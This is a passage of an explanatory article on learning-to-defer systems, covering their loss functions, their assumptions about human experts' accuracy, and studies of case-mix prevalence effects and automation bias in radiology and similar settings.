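# When the human expert does not behave as learning-to-defer models assume

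## What is learning to defer, and what does it assume about the human expert?

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods in which developers train a model together with a rule for deciding, case by case, whether the model or a human expert answers. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), with loan approval, medical diagnosis and criminal justice in mind. It grew out of rejection learning, which goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In rejection learning, a model may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time, regardless of who handles the case afterwards. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with one based on the mistakes a particular expert would make.

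Suppose a hospital has a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and returns a diagnosis of whether the heart is enlarged, and a radiologist who can read the images the classifier does not handle. A second function, the rejector, takes the same image and returns 0 if the classifier's diagnosis stands and 1 if the image goes to the radiologist. If the rejector sends 200 of 1,000 images to the radiologist, those 200 are the deferred set, and the coverage (the share of images for which the classifier's diagnosis stands) is 80%. To score the classifier or the radiologist, the hospital also needs a reference label for each image, which is the answer it treats as correct, whatever its source.

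Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence is low ignores how well the expert would do on the same cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. A confidence threshold would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the detector's uncertain answer. Conversely, where the doctor is very good, deferring can be better even when the detector is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues also prove that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is the same on every example. Learning to defer can therefore improve on rejection learning only where the expert's accuracy varies from case to case and developers can estimate that variation.

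### The loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the problem in a form that much later work has kept. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for the reference label, $m$ for the radiologist's answer, $h$ for the classifier and $r$ for the rejector. The combined 0-1 loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

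where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is less forbidding than it looks: the loss is the share of cases in which whoever answered was wrong.

The best rejector follows from comparing two error rates on each image. If the classifier answers, the best it can do is name the most probable class, and it errs with probability $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. If the radiologist answers, the error probability is $1-P(m=y\mid x)$. The rule that minimises the loss picks the smaller of these, so it defers when

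$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

that is, when the probability that the expert is correct on $x$ is at least the classifier's highest class probability. On an image where an enlarged heart has probability 0.7 and the radiologist is right with probability 0.8, the image goes to the radiologist. With a radiologist at 0.65 it stays with the classifier.

The radiologist may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, and $P(m=y\mid x)$ averages over that information. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an added cost $c(x)$ for consulting the expert. The system then defers only if the radiologist's probability of being correct exceeds the classifier's by at least $c(x)$.

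### Training by way of a surrogate loss

The 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 as a prediction flips, so it has no useful slope for a training algorithm to follow. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes as a proxy for the original target loss. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. A network with $K$ diagnoses gets $K+1$ outputs, and a softmax turns these into positive shares $s_1,\dots,s_K,s_\perp$ that add up to 1, with $s_\perp$ the share for deferral. The surrogate for one training case is

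$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp(x)$$

Minimising the left-hand term raises the share of the correct diagnosis. Minimising the right-hand term raises the share of deferral, but only on cases the expert got right. Training therefore needs triples of input, reference label $y$ and expert answer $m$, because the surrogate depends on whether $m$ matches $y$. That match is the only information about the expert that the surrogate uses, one bit per case, so it makes no difference which wrong answer the expert gave.

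Minimizing the surrogate leads to the right rule. At the minimum, each diagnosis $k$ has the share $P(y=k\mid x)/(1+p)$ and deferral has the share $p/(1+p)$, where $p = P(m=y\mid x)$. In the example with class probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and a radiologist at 0.8, the shares are about 0.39 and 0.17 for the two diagnoses and 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the largest share, as it should. Statisticians call a surrogate consistent if minimizing it over all possible functions gives the optimal rule, as it does here.

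Real networks can represent only some functions, and the theory for this restricted case took longer to settle. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts a 2023 result by Mozannar and others that earlier consistent surrogates can miss a good linear classifier and deferral function even when a pair with zero error exists. Researchers have since found surrogates without that defect, including for systems with several experts. All of these guarantees concern how well training recovers the best rule for a given joint distribution of images, labels and expert answers. They don't cover the case where the expert's answers follow a different distribution after deployment.

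Training both parts together also changes the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate cases with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither, but a jointly trained one can ignore the expert's group and get the other right. In 200 similar simulated trials, their method beat separately trained models by an average of 6.4 percentage points at its best setting, where the classifier was trained to ignore every case the expert had answered correctly. However, this leaves no competent classifier to fall back on for those cases if the expert turns out worse than expected.

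*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, describes an alternative called staged learning, in which developers fit the classifier first and then fit a separate model of when the human errs. This keeps the classifier usable on every case. The rule still uses the same comparison and still relies on an estimate of the expert's accuracy.

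### Experts made of code

Most of the experiments behind these methods involve no live expert. Madras and colleagues used "semi-synthetic" data because real decision-making data were hard to obtain and evaluate. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image tests, the simulated expert is perfect on the first $k$ of ten classes and guesses at random on the rest. Their simulated chest X-ray expert is correct with one fixed probability if the image shows support devices and with another if it does not. The accuracy of such experts depends only on the image, by construction. These tests can show that a training method finds the right rule for a simulated expert, but not that radiologists resemble that expert.

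In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report what they believe is the first evaluation on real medical images with human readings. They used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Standard learning to defer reached an accuracy of 0.920, which was no more accurate than the AI alone (0.920) and barely more than the unaided radiologists (0.919). A variant that could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's output reached 0.975. On two larger datasets, for which Sun and colleagues simulated the AI's answers, the standard method was more accurate than both the AI alone and the human experts alone. On CheXpert, for example, it reached 0.950, compared with 0.910 for the better of the two.

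The null result is weak evidence. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting on a dataset of this size, and because different radiologists had read different images, they had to pool the readings into a single "meta-expert", which blurs the individual strengths that a rejector is supposed to exploit. Even these human readings give only the radiologists' offline accuracy, meaning accuracy on cases answered before any deferral system was in use. A hospital needs to know accuracy under deferral, or how often the radiologist is right on the deferred set while the system is running.

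### What the expert's term takes for granted

Putting the offline figure in place of the running one is legitimate only if $P(m=y\mid x)$ really is a function of $x$ alone. Madras and colleagues say as much when they describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". The optimal rule adds a further condition, which is easy to overlook. It minimises the loss one image at a time, and that works only if sending one image to the radiologist has no effect on what happens to the next. Spelled out for the hospital, the assumptions are these:

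- The radiologist's accuracy does not depend on the rejector. An image gets the same reading whether it arrives in an ordinary mixed worklist or in a pile that a machine has picked out as hard.
- Accuracy does not depend on what the radiologist is shown. The classifier's diagnosis, a confidence score or a notice that the machine has passed on the case would make no difference. Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditioned Advice*, make a related point: the usual set-up fixes the information available to each expert at decision time, while many modern systems can choose what to pass along.
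- Accuracy does not depend on time, neither on the hour of the shift nor on the year. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, find this assumption in most earlier work. Dropping it turns the expert's side of the rule into $P_t(m_t=y\mid x)$, with a different threshold comparison at each moment $t$.
- Accuracy does not depend on workload. The two-hundredth deferred image of the day gets the same care as the second.
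- The radiologist is always free. In the basic loss a deferred case gets an answer at once, however many others are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead lets the cost of deferral vary with the state of the system, because experts have limited capacity, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes simulated experts who are available in some rounds and not in others.
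- Somebody has recorded the radiologist's answer for every training image, including the thousands of easy ones that no hospital would pay a specialist to read twice.
- The reference label is independent of the radiologist. If the hospital takes the radiologist's own report as the correct answer, then $m=y$ on every image, the estimated accuracy is 100%, and the rule defers everything.

When these assumptions fail, some of the resulting problems are easier to notice than others. If expert answers are missing from the training data, developers can see the gap and must collect more readings or fill it with estimates. If a radiologist is busy, the queue grows. But if the expert's accuracy shifts because of the rejector, the display or the workload, there is no similar sign, and the system keeps deferring the same cases based on an accuracy estimate that is no longer correct.

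*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known early list of problems with learning to defer. In its running example, online fraud detection, a model screens thousands of purchases a day and human analysts review only the most difficult, perhaps 5%. The paper's clearest point is that learning to defer requires a human prediction for every training case, which a team hired to review the hardest few per cent cannot supply. Worse, a deferral system already in use collects human predictions only on the cases it defers, so its own records lack the data needed to retrain it.

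They also saw that experts are not always available, and identified two problems. If analysts become unavailable, a classifier that has specialised in other cases has to answer theirs too, and does it badly. And if one analyst is better than everybody else at everything, the rule assigns that analyst every deferred case, when it should save that person for the hardest ones.

Their abstract describes the requirement for ground-truth reference labels independent of the humans as "often unfeasible". The body of the paper then develops a related problem, selective labels, in which the decision prevents anyone from observing the label. For example, when somebody declines a purchase, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent. The paper gives much less attention to the separate problem of labels written by the expert.

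Near the end of their paper, Leitão and colleagues note that decision-makers may change their behaviour over time as they learn, revise their beliefs or respond to outside influences. They do not discuss an analyst who tires over an afternoon. Fraud analysts do see the model's score, and Leitão and colleagues object that a specialised classifier would not produce a useful one for deferred cases. They do not address whether seeing a score, good or bad, changes the analyst's own accuracy.

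Their list omits two assumptions. They treat capacity as a limit on the number of reviews, not as something that affects how good each review is. And although their analysts see only the most difficult purchases, they don't ask whether this changes how well the analysts judge them. Four years later, Punzi and colleagues repeat the complaint about missing human predictions and add that the expert in use is rarely the one who supplied the training data. They also observe that most existing hybrid systems implicitly assume "static human capabilities". This covers both omissions in general terms, but they don't explain what makes the capabilities change.

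### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The classifier is right on 95% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, so alone it makes 760 plus 120, or 880, correct diagnoses. The radiologist's offline accuracy on the hard images is 80%. Because this is higher than the classifier's 60%, the rule defers all 200 hard images to the radiologist, which raises the expected total to 760 plus 160, or 920.

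That forecast fails if the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred set differs from the offline figure, even if the images and the classifier stay the same.

| Radiologist's accuracy under deferral | Correct on the 200 hard images | Correct in total | Compared with the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 920 | +40 |
| 70% | 140 | 900 | +20 |
| 60% | 120 | 880 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 860 | −20 |

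Each percentage point of accuracy the radiologist loses on the deferred images means two fewer correct diagnoses. A fall from 80% to 70% halves the expected gain, and below 60% the hospital would do better to switch the rejector off. The break-even point is the classifier's accuracy on the deferred images, so a better classifier leaves less room for the radiologist's accuracy to fall. If the classifier were 75% accurate on those images, deferring to a radiologist whose accuracy had fallen to 70% would lower overall accuracy.

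Counting the radiologist's time narrows the margin again. If the hospital counts each reading as a tenth of a misdiagnosis, 200 readings count as 20 errors. The forecast gain then falls from 40 to 20, and the break-even accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

Joint training can make matters worse in a way the table doesn't show. For example, the classifier's accuracy on the hard images might drop from 60% to 50% because it didn't have to handle them during training. Nobody would notice as long as the radiologist got 80% of them right. If the radiologist were away, the total would fall to 860, 20 fewer than with an ordinarily trained classifier. The rejector would also keep deferring to a radiologist whose accuracy was 55%, because it compares the radiologist with a classifier at 50%, even though an ordinarily trained classifier would do better than both.

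The hospital could detect the shortfall if it obtained independent reference labels for a sample of deferred cases. With 200 cases, the standard error on an accuracy near 80% is about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 70% would stand out. With 30, the standard error is about 7 points, and the same fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

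## Does an expert's accuracy change when only selected cases arrive?

A hospital may check a sample of deferred X-rays and find that its radiologist is right less often than in the offline records. The lower accuracy alone does not identify the cause. The deferred images may be harder, which is a selection effect, or the radiologist may be answering the same images differently because of the other images around them, which is a change in behaviour.

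Suppose the radiologist's offline accuracy is 94% on the 800 easy images and 80% on the 200 hard ones, or about 91% overall. If the rejector defers only the hard images and the radiologist gets 80% of them right, selection explains the whole 11-point fall. This does the rejector no harm, because its rule uses the 80% accuracy on hard images, not the overall 91%. If the radiologist gets only 70% right, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the further 10-point fall is a change in behaviour. Offline records could not have predicted this change, because every image in them arrived in the ordinary mix. To allow for it, the expert's term in the rule would have to be $P_r(m=y\mid x)$, which depends on the rejector $r$ because $r$ decides which other images the radiologist sees.

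### How the mix of cases moves a reader's threshold

Psychologists usually explain such changes with signal detection theory. In its simplest form, the theory represents the evidence for disease that a reader sees in an X-ray as a single number. For healthy images, this number follows a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for diseased images it follows the same curve centred on, say, 2. The reader reports disease whenever the number exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, $d'$, measures how well the reader can tell diseased images from healthy ones. Raising the threshold leads to more missed disease and fewer false alarms but doesn't change $d'$.

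If a share $p$ of the images show disease, the reader makes the fewest errors with the threshold at

$$t=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is the point where an image is as likely to be diseased as healthy. With $d'=2$, the formula gives these results:

| Share of images showing disease | Threshold | Diseased images found (sensitivity) | Healthy images cleared (specificity) | All images correct |
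|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 98% | 93% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | over 99.9% | 99% |

When 10% of the images are diseased, the reader misses more than half of the diseased ones but still gets more images right overall than in the half-and-half pile, because the reader makes almost no errors on the healthy majority. The reader labels an image with evidence of 1.5 as diseased in the half-and-half pile and as healthy in the 10% pile, although the reader's ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones hasn't changed.

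Real people move in this direction, though not as far. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At the lowest of these rates, the error-minimising reader in the table would miss 90%. People who consider a miss worse than a false alarm would sensibly use a lower threshold than the formula recommends.

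How often targets appear affects how people search for them, and the evidence for this prevalence effect is extensive. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers raised their thresholds by a large margin (a standardised difference of 1.80), while their sensitivity ($d'$) showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but its true size is probably somewhat smaller than this estimate, since small studies reported the largest shifts and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

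An older study comes closest to testing this on working radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital practice's normal worklist over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, so half the cases they saw had cancer. The practice missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy on these 100 cases was therefore 75% in the clinic and about 80% in the laboratory.

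Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the laboratory readers knew their readings would not affect any patient. They argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Varying only prevalence within one setting would be nearly impossible, because radiologists would immediately notice if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal mammograms.

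The threshold model implies that a deferral system's estimate of the expert's accuracy can be too high or too low. For example, a group of suspicious images might be half diseased and as easy to tell apart as the images in the table. If the radiologist reads them scattered through a worklist where 10% of images show disease, sensitivity is 46% and specificity is 98%, so accuracy on the group is 72%. Developers would enter 72% into the deferral rule. But if the rejector sends these images separately and the radiologist lowers the threshold to suit, selective deferral would raise accuracy to 84%.

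### A study of lopsided deferred sets

That good outcome requires a reader who notices the new mix of cases and responds in the right direction. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people who believed they were handling cases deferred by an AI model, and found that they responded in the opposite direction.

They first compared three rejectors, or methods for choosing which cases to defer: a plain confidence threshold, a method that compares the classifier's confidence with a model of human error, and a joint training method with a surrogate loss. On a set of chest X-rays in which pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) made up 3.21% of the training images, all three deferred the rare class far more often than the common one. When a tenth of all images were deferred, the confidence threshold deferred 48% of the pneumothorax images, the human-error comparison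 46% and joint training 38%. This need not be a fault, since a classifier that has seen few examples of a condition should defer more of them. Pneumothorax would still make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred images if the test set had the same mix as the training set.

Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data of three other datasets so that this class would dominate the deferred cases. For galaxy pictures, its share of the deferred cases rose from 51% to 90% under joint training and from 53% to 91% under the confidence threshold, but only from 46% to 67% under the human-error comparison. For a set of offensive tweets, the share ended at about 90% or slightly above under all three methods. For a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects, it rose from around 6% to around 30%. A hospital would see a similar imbalance in its deferred cases if a condition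 were rare in its training data but common among its patients.

The human experiment used the galaxy images, which people without training can sort into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online through Prolific and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each participant read that a model had passed them 150 images because it judged human involvement safer, saw six examples of each class, did four practice trials and then classified the 150 images. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth images. For the others, 90% of the images belonged to one class. Participants were not told the split or whether their answers were right. All groups drew on the same two pools of 135 images, so harder images cannot explain a difference between groups.

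The table gives the average accuracy. The figures marked with an asterisk, and the last column, follow from the others by arithmetic.

| Group | Smooth images correct | Non-smooth images correct | All images correct | Answers that were "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | about 57% |
| 50% smooth | 0.72 | 0.78* | 0.75 | about 47% |
| 10% smooth | 0.79 | 0.65* | 0.66 | about 40% |

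People were least accurate on whichever class made up most of the cases they received. This is the opposite of the classic prevalence effect, in which people are less accurate on the rare class. The interaction between group and class was very strong ($\chi^2(2)=278.95$, $p<.001$), although one of the underlying comparisons, between 0.72 and 0.79, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

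Overall accuracy was ten points higher in the balanced group, yet the main effect of group was not significant ($p=.735$). This is probably because the statistical model gives the two classes equal weight, and on that basis the groups score about 0.74, 0.75 and 0.72. A second model in the same paper leaves class out, so each image counts once, and there the group effect is significant ($p=.007$). The results don't conflict, because the two models measure different things. Participants in the lopsided groups were roughly as good at telling the classes apart as those in the balanced group, but they had shifted their decision thresholds in the wrong direction for the mix of images they saw. This lowered the share of deferred images answered correctly, which is the measure a hospital cares about.

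Pesenti and colleagues suggest an explanation they call the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered B six times in a row on a multiple-choice exam starts to suspect a mistake and switches to C against their better judgement. Participants who expected a roughly even mix of galaxy types may have done the same. The last column fits this explanation, since the share of "smooth" answers stayed between 40% and 57% while the true share ranged from 10% to 90%. The researchers also ran an exploratory analysis of only the trials where a participant switched answers. In both lopsided groups, switches were correct less often after longer runs of identical answers. In the balanced group, the length of the run made no such difference.

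The analysis of runs is weaker evidence for the test-taker's effect than it appears, because switches can become less accurate after long runs even if participants ignore runs. A participant with no memory, who answered every image independently at the average rates of the 90% smooth group, would be right in only 20% of switches to "non-smooth", because so few images are non-smooth, but in 98% of switches to "smooth". Long runs are mostly runs of "smooth", so the switches that end them are mostly to "non-smooth". This participant's switches would therefore be correct 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. For the balanced group, the same calculation gives 75% whatever the run length. The model that Pesenti and colleagues describe does not separate the two directions of switching, so it cannot rule out this explanation. They also say that the evidence for the effect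 is not conclusive.

### Feedback and prior knowledge

Another possible explanation matters for whether the galaxy result would carry over to experts. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments in which people judge whether coloured dots are blue or purple. When blue dots become rare and participants get no feedback, they start to call more of the ambiguous dots blue, which researchers call prevalence-induced concept change. When the same people get feedback after each dot, the shift reverses into the ordinary prevalence effect. Without feedback, people can infer how common something is only from their own answers, and someone who has answered "not blue" for a long time may conclude that their idea of blue is too narrow.

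The galaxy study had ambiguous categories, gave no feedback and did not state the mix of cases. This reversal appears most reliably under those conditions, and it would produce the same pattern as the test-taker's effect. The practical difference between the two is what would remove the pattern. Caruso and colleagues found significantly larger prevalence effects in studies that gave feedback on every trial than in studies that gave none.

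Experts respond to feedback too. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 people who review blood smears professionally to spot blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20% partway through. Both groups raised their thresholds for reporting a blast cell when they received feedback, the professionals by less, but neither group adjusted reliably without it. The professionals were already cautious about reporting blast cells when these made up half the images, possibly because they were used to seeing fewer of them at work.

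A radiologist reading deferred cases seldom gets immediate feedback but already has expectations about how common a disease is. The radiologist might keep the old threshold, as the blood-smear readers did without feedback, or gradually realize that the deferred cases are unusual. The galaxy study cannot show which is more likely, because its crowd workers had first seen the task only ten minutes earlier. The researchers had also removed poor images, odd viewing angles and galaxies on which earlier annotators disagreed too much, so the images were not a fully realistic deferred set. The study does refute the assumption that accuracy on an image never depends on the other images in the set, but it gives little guidance on the size or even the direction of the effect in a hospital.

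### Radiologists with an enriched list

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closer to a setting where the expert sees only selected cases. It used mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, 379 from women diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 from women who stayed healthy. Three breast radiologists read the exams without being told how many cancers there were. As in normal Swedish practice, two radiologists read each exam and discussed it if either flagged it. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared 67% of the healthy women. They therefore recalled 75 more women with cancer and 118 more healthy women.

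Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the readers gradually realised how many cancers the list held and lowered their thresholds without meaning to. The prevalence effect predicts this shift, which is the opposite of what the galaxy participants did. But a lower threshold explains only part of the change. On the two-curve model, the original figures correspond to a $d'$ of about 2.4. A reader with that $d'$ who lowered the threshold far enough to find 81% of the cancers would still clear 94% of the healthy women. The study readers cleared 67%, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.3, so they were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. A likely reason is that, unlike the original radiologists, they had no biopsy history, reported symptoms or earlier images to go by. They were also different people. The prevalence of cancer may account for the extra cancers found, but probably not for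 most of the false alarms.

In a later session, the same radiologists read the list again with an AI system's scores displayed. The system's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its developers had not tuned the system to this list. The readers moved part of the way back towards that threshold, recalling 75% of the women with cancer and clearing 86% of the healthy ones.

AITIC, a Spanish screening trial, removed low-risk exams from radiologists' workload in live use. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that researchers applied both standard double reading and an AI strategy to exams from more than 30,000 women. In the AI strategy, an AI system classed low-risk exams as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces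 workload* reports that radiologists using this strategy read about a third of the exams, found 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women, while the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer did not fall.

Removing exams from the reading list could not by itself have raised the total number of recalls, so the radiologists must have read the remaining exams differently than they would have under standard reading. The trial cannot show how much of this difference came from the enriched list and how much from the AI support, because both were introduced together.

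One earlier experiment is more encouraging about delegation to people in general. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, reports that Hemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that delegation by an AI system improved people's task performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Pesenti and colleagues describe the comparison as one between real deferred items and items drawn at random, so people in the two conditions answered different questions. A working rejector defers items that people are good at, so selection alone may explain the better performance. The gain in satisfaction is harder to explain that way, which is a reason not to assume that selected cases always make for worse work.

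### What developers could do about it

The simplest remedy is to tell experts what mix of cases they will receive, which Pesenti and colleagues propose but did not test. There is some reason to expect an effect. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Trueblood and others in which novices and professionals raised their thresholds after reading that blast cells would be rare, even without feedback. They also cite one by Littlefair and colleagues in which radiologists received different statements about prevalence before reading the same chest X-rays. The information changed the radiologists' behaviour but did not improve it, since sensitivity did not change significantly and specificity fell.

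Experts who know the mix of cases might miss more of the rare class, even if they use the information perfectly. In the galaxy group with 90% smooth images, a participant using the threshold that minimises errors would raise their accuracy from 65% to about 91%, but would recognise fewer than one in five of the non-smooth galaxies. The actual participants recognised 86% of them. If the rare class were blades among harmless pointed objects in airport luggage, the extra misses would outweigh the gain in accuracy. Developers who tell experts the mix should therefore also tell them how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and should score them accordingly. They would also have to revise the message each time they adjust the rejector.

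Another remedy is to mix ordinary cases into the deferred pile, but this gives back some of the work that deferral saves the expert. If 180 of 200 deferred images come from one class, balancing the set takes 160 extra images from the other, so the radiologist reads 360 images to supply 200 answers. The hospital must also already know the diagnoses of the extra images to balance the set. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a similar idea in simulated breast screening by adding fake targets to a pile where real ones were rare. Participants found more targets, but in one of the experiments false alarms almost tripled, to a rate of about 20%, and the ability to tell targets from non-targets did not improve. The added cases moved participants' threshold for reporting a target, which is the only effect the theory predicts.

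Inserted cases may be more useful for measurement. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely audit readers by inserting cases whose diagnosis is settled. For a deferral system, an informative version would randomly assign half of a sample of deferred images to the deferred pile and scatter the other half through an ordinary worklist, then compare the radiologist's accuracy on the two halves. Both halves are equally hard on average, so any difference would come from the radiologist's behaviour. With 200 images in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, too large to detect a fall from 80% to 75% reliably. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, found that people who had just worked through a low-prevalence block with feedback stayed more conservative in the next block. A radiologist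 who comes to the deferred pile straight from routine screening may therefore read it differently from one who starts the day with it.

If the hospital retrains the rejector on a measurement from the running system, the new rejector sends the expert a different mix of cases, which can change the accuracy the hospital has just measured. Machine-learning researchers study such loops as performative prediction, in which using a model alters the data it will later learn from. A policy is stable if retraining on the data it generates gives the same policy back. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) applies this idea to models that learn from human decisions that earlier versions of the model helped to shape, and notes that there can be several stable points, some better than others.

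A hospital could settle on the worse of two stable policies for the suspicious images described earlier. The radiologist gets 72% of them right when they are scattered through an ordinary worklist and 84% when they arrive in a batch of their own. Suppose the classifier gets 78% right. If the hospital starts by leaving these images to the classifier and audits the radiologist on the ordinary worklist, it will measure 72% at every audit and keep concluding that the classifier is better. If it starts by deferring them to the radiologist, it will measure 84% and keep deferring. The second policy gets 6 more images in every hundred right.

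A radiologist who reacted like the galaxy participants could cause a different problem. If the radiologist were 80% accurate on images scattered among others but 55% accurate on the same images when they arrived together, and the classifier were 60% accurate on them, the hospital would switch deferral on after one audit and off after the next. In both cases, the records from one policy wrongly predict results under the other, so the hospital has to try each policy for long enough to measure it.

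## What happens when the expert sees the model's prediction or is told it has deferred?

A deferral system affects what experts see as well as which cases they receive. When the classifier defers an X-ray to a radiologist, the hospital has to decide whether to tell the radiologist that the case was deferred and whether to show the classifier's diagnosis. Most tests of learning to defer skip both decisions because they involve no live experts.

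In such a test, developers take cases for which they already have the model's answers and the answers that people gave on their own. They count the model's answer on the cases it keeps and the human's answer on the rest:

$$\hat A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-r_i)\,\mathbb{1}[h_i=y_i]+r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i=y_i]\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the rejector defers case $i$ and 0 if it does not. The person who gave the answer $m_i$ had no AI to look at. In the running system, the same person works with some display $s$ (a notice of deferral, a prediction, both or neither) and may give a different answer, $m_i^s$. The forecast is therefore off by the share of deferred cases times the change in the expert's accuracy on them. If the system defers 20% of cases and the notice costs the expert 10 points of accuracy, the team loses 2 points.

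Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) state in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that such simulations assume people who learn that an AI has abstained decide as they would without an AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had already objected in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that most earlier work assumed people behave the same way inside a team as outside it.

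The assumption would fail even for an ideal reader, because being told that the model has deferred gives the reader information about the image. In the chest X-ray test by Pesenti and colleagues, pneumothorax would be four or five times as common among the deferred images as in the training set. A radiologist who knew this should raise the estimated chance of pneumothorax before looking at a deferred image. In the two-curve model with $d'=2$, an error-minimising reader who learned that the share of diseased images had risen from 3% to 15% would find about 55% of them instead of 23%. Real readers may respond less, or in the wrong direction, but there is no reason to expect that they won't respond at all.

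### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other evidence. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) describe it as over-reliance on automation. They add that decision aids improve performance in most studies, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors these aids introduce. *Black Box Warning* cites an example in which clinicians reviewing computer-read electrocardiograms accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Following wrong advice in this way is called an error of commission. People can also make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

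Complacency means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it.

A possible example comes from *Automation bias in action*, in which Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first worked unaided and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on 14 cancers the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. With the tool, their eyes also settled on the images less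 often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time.

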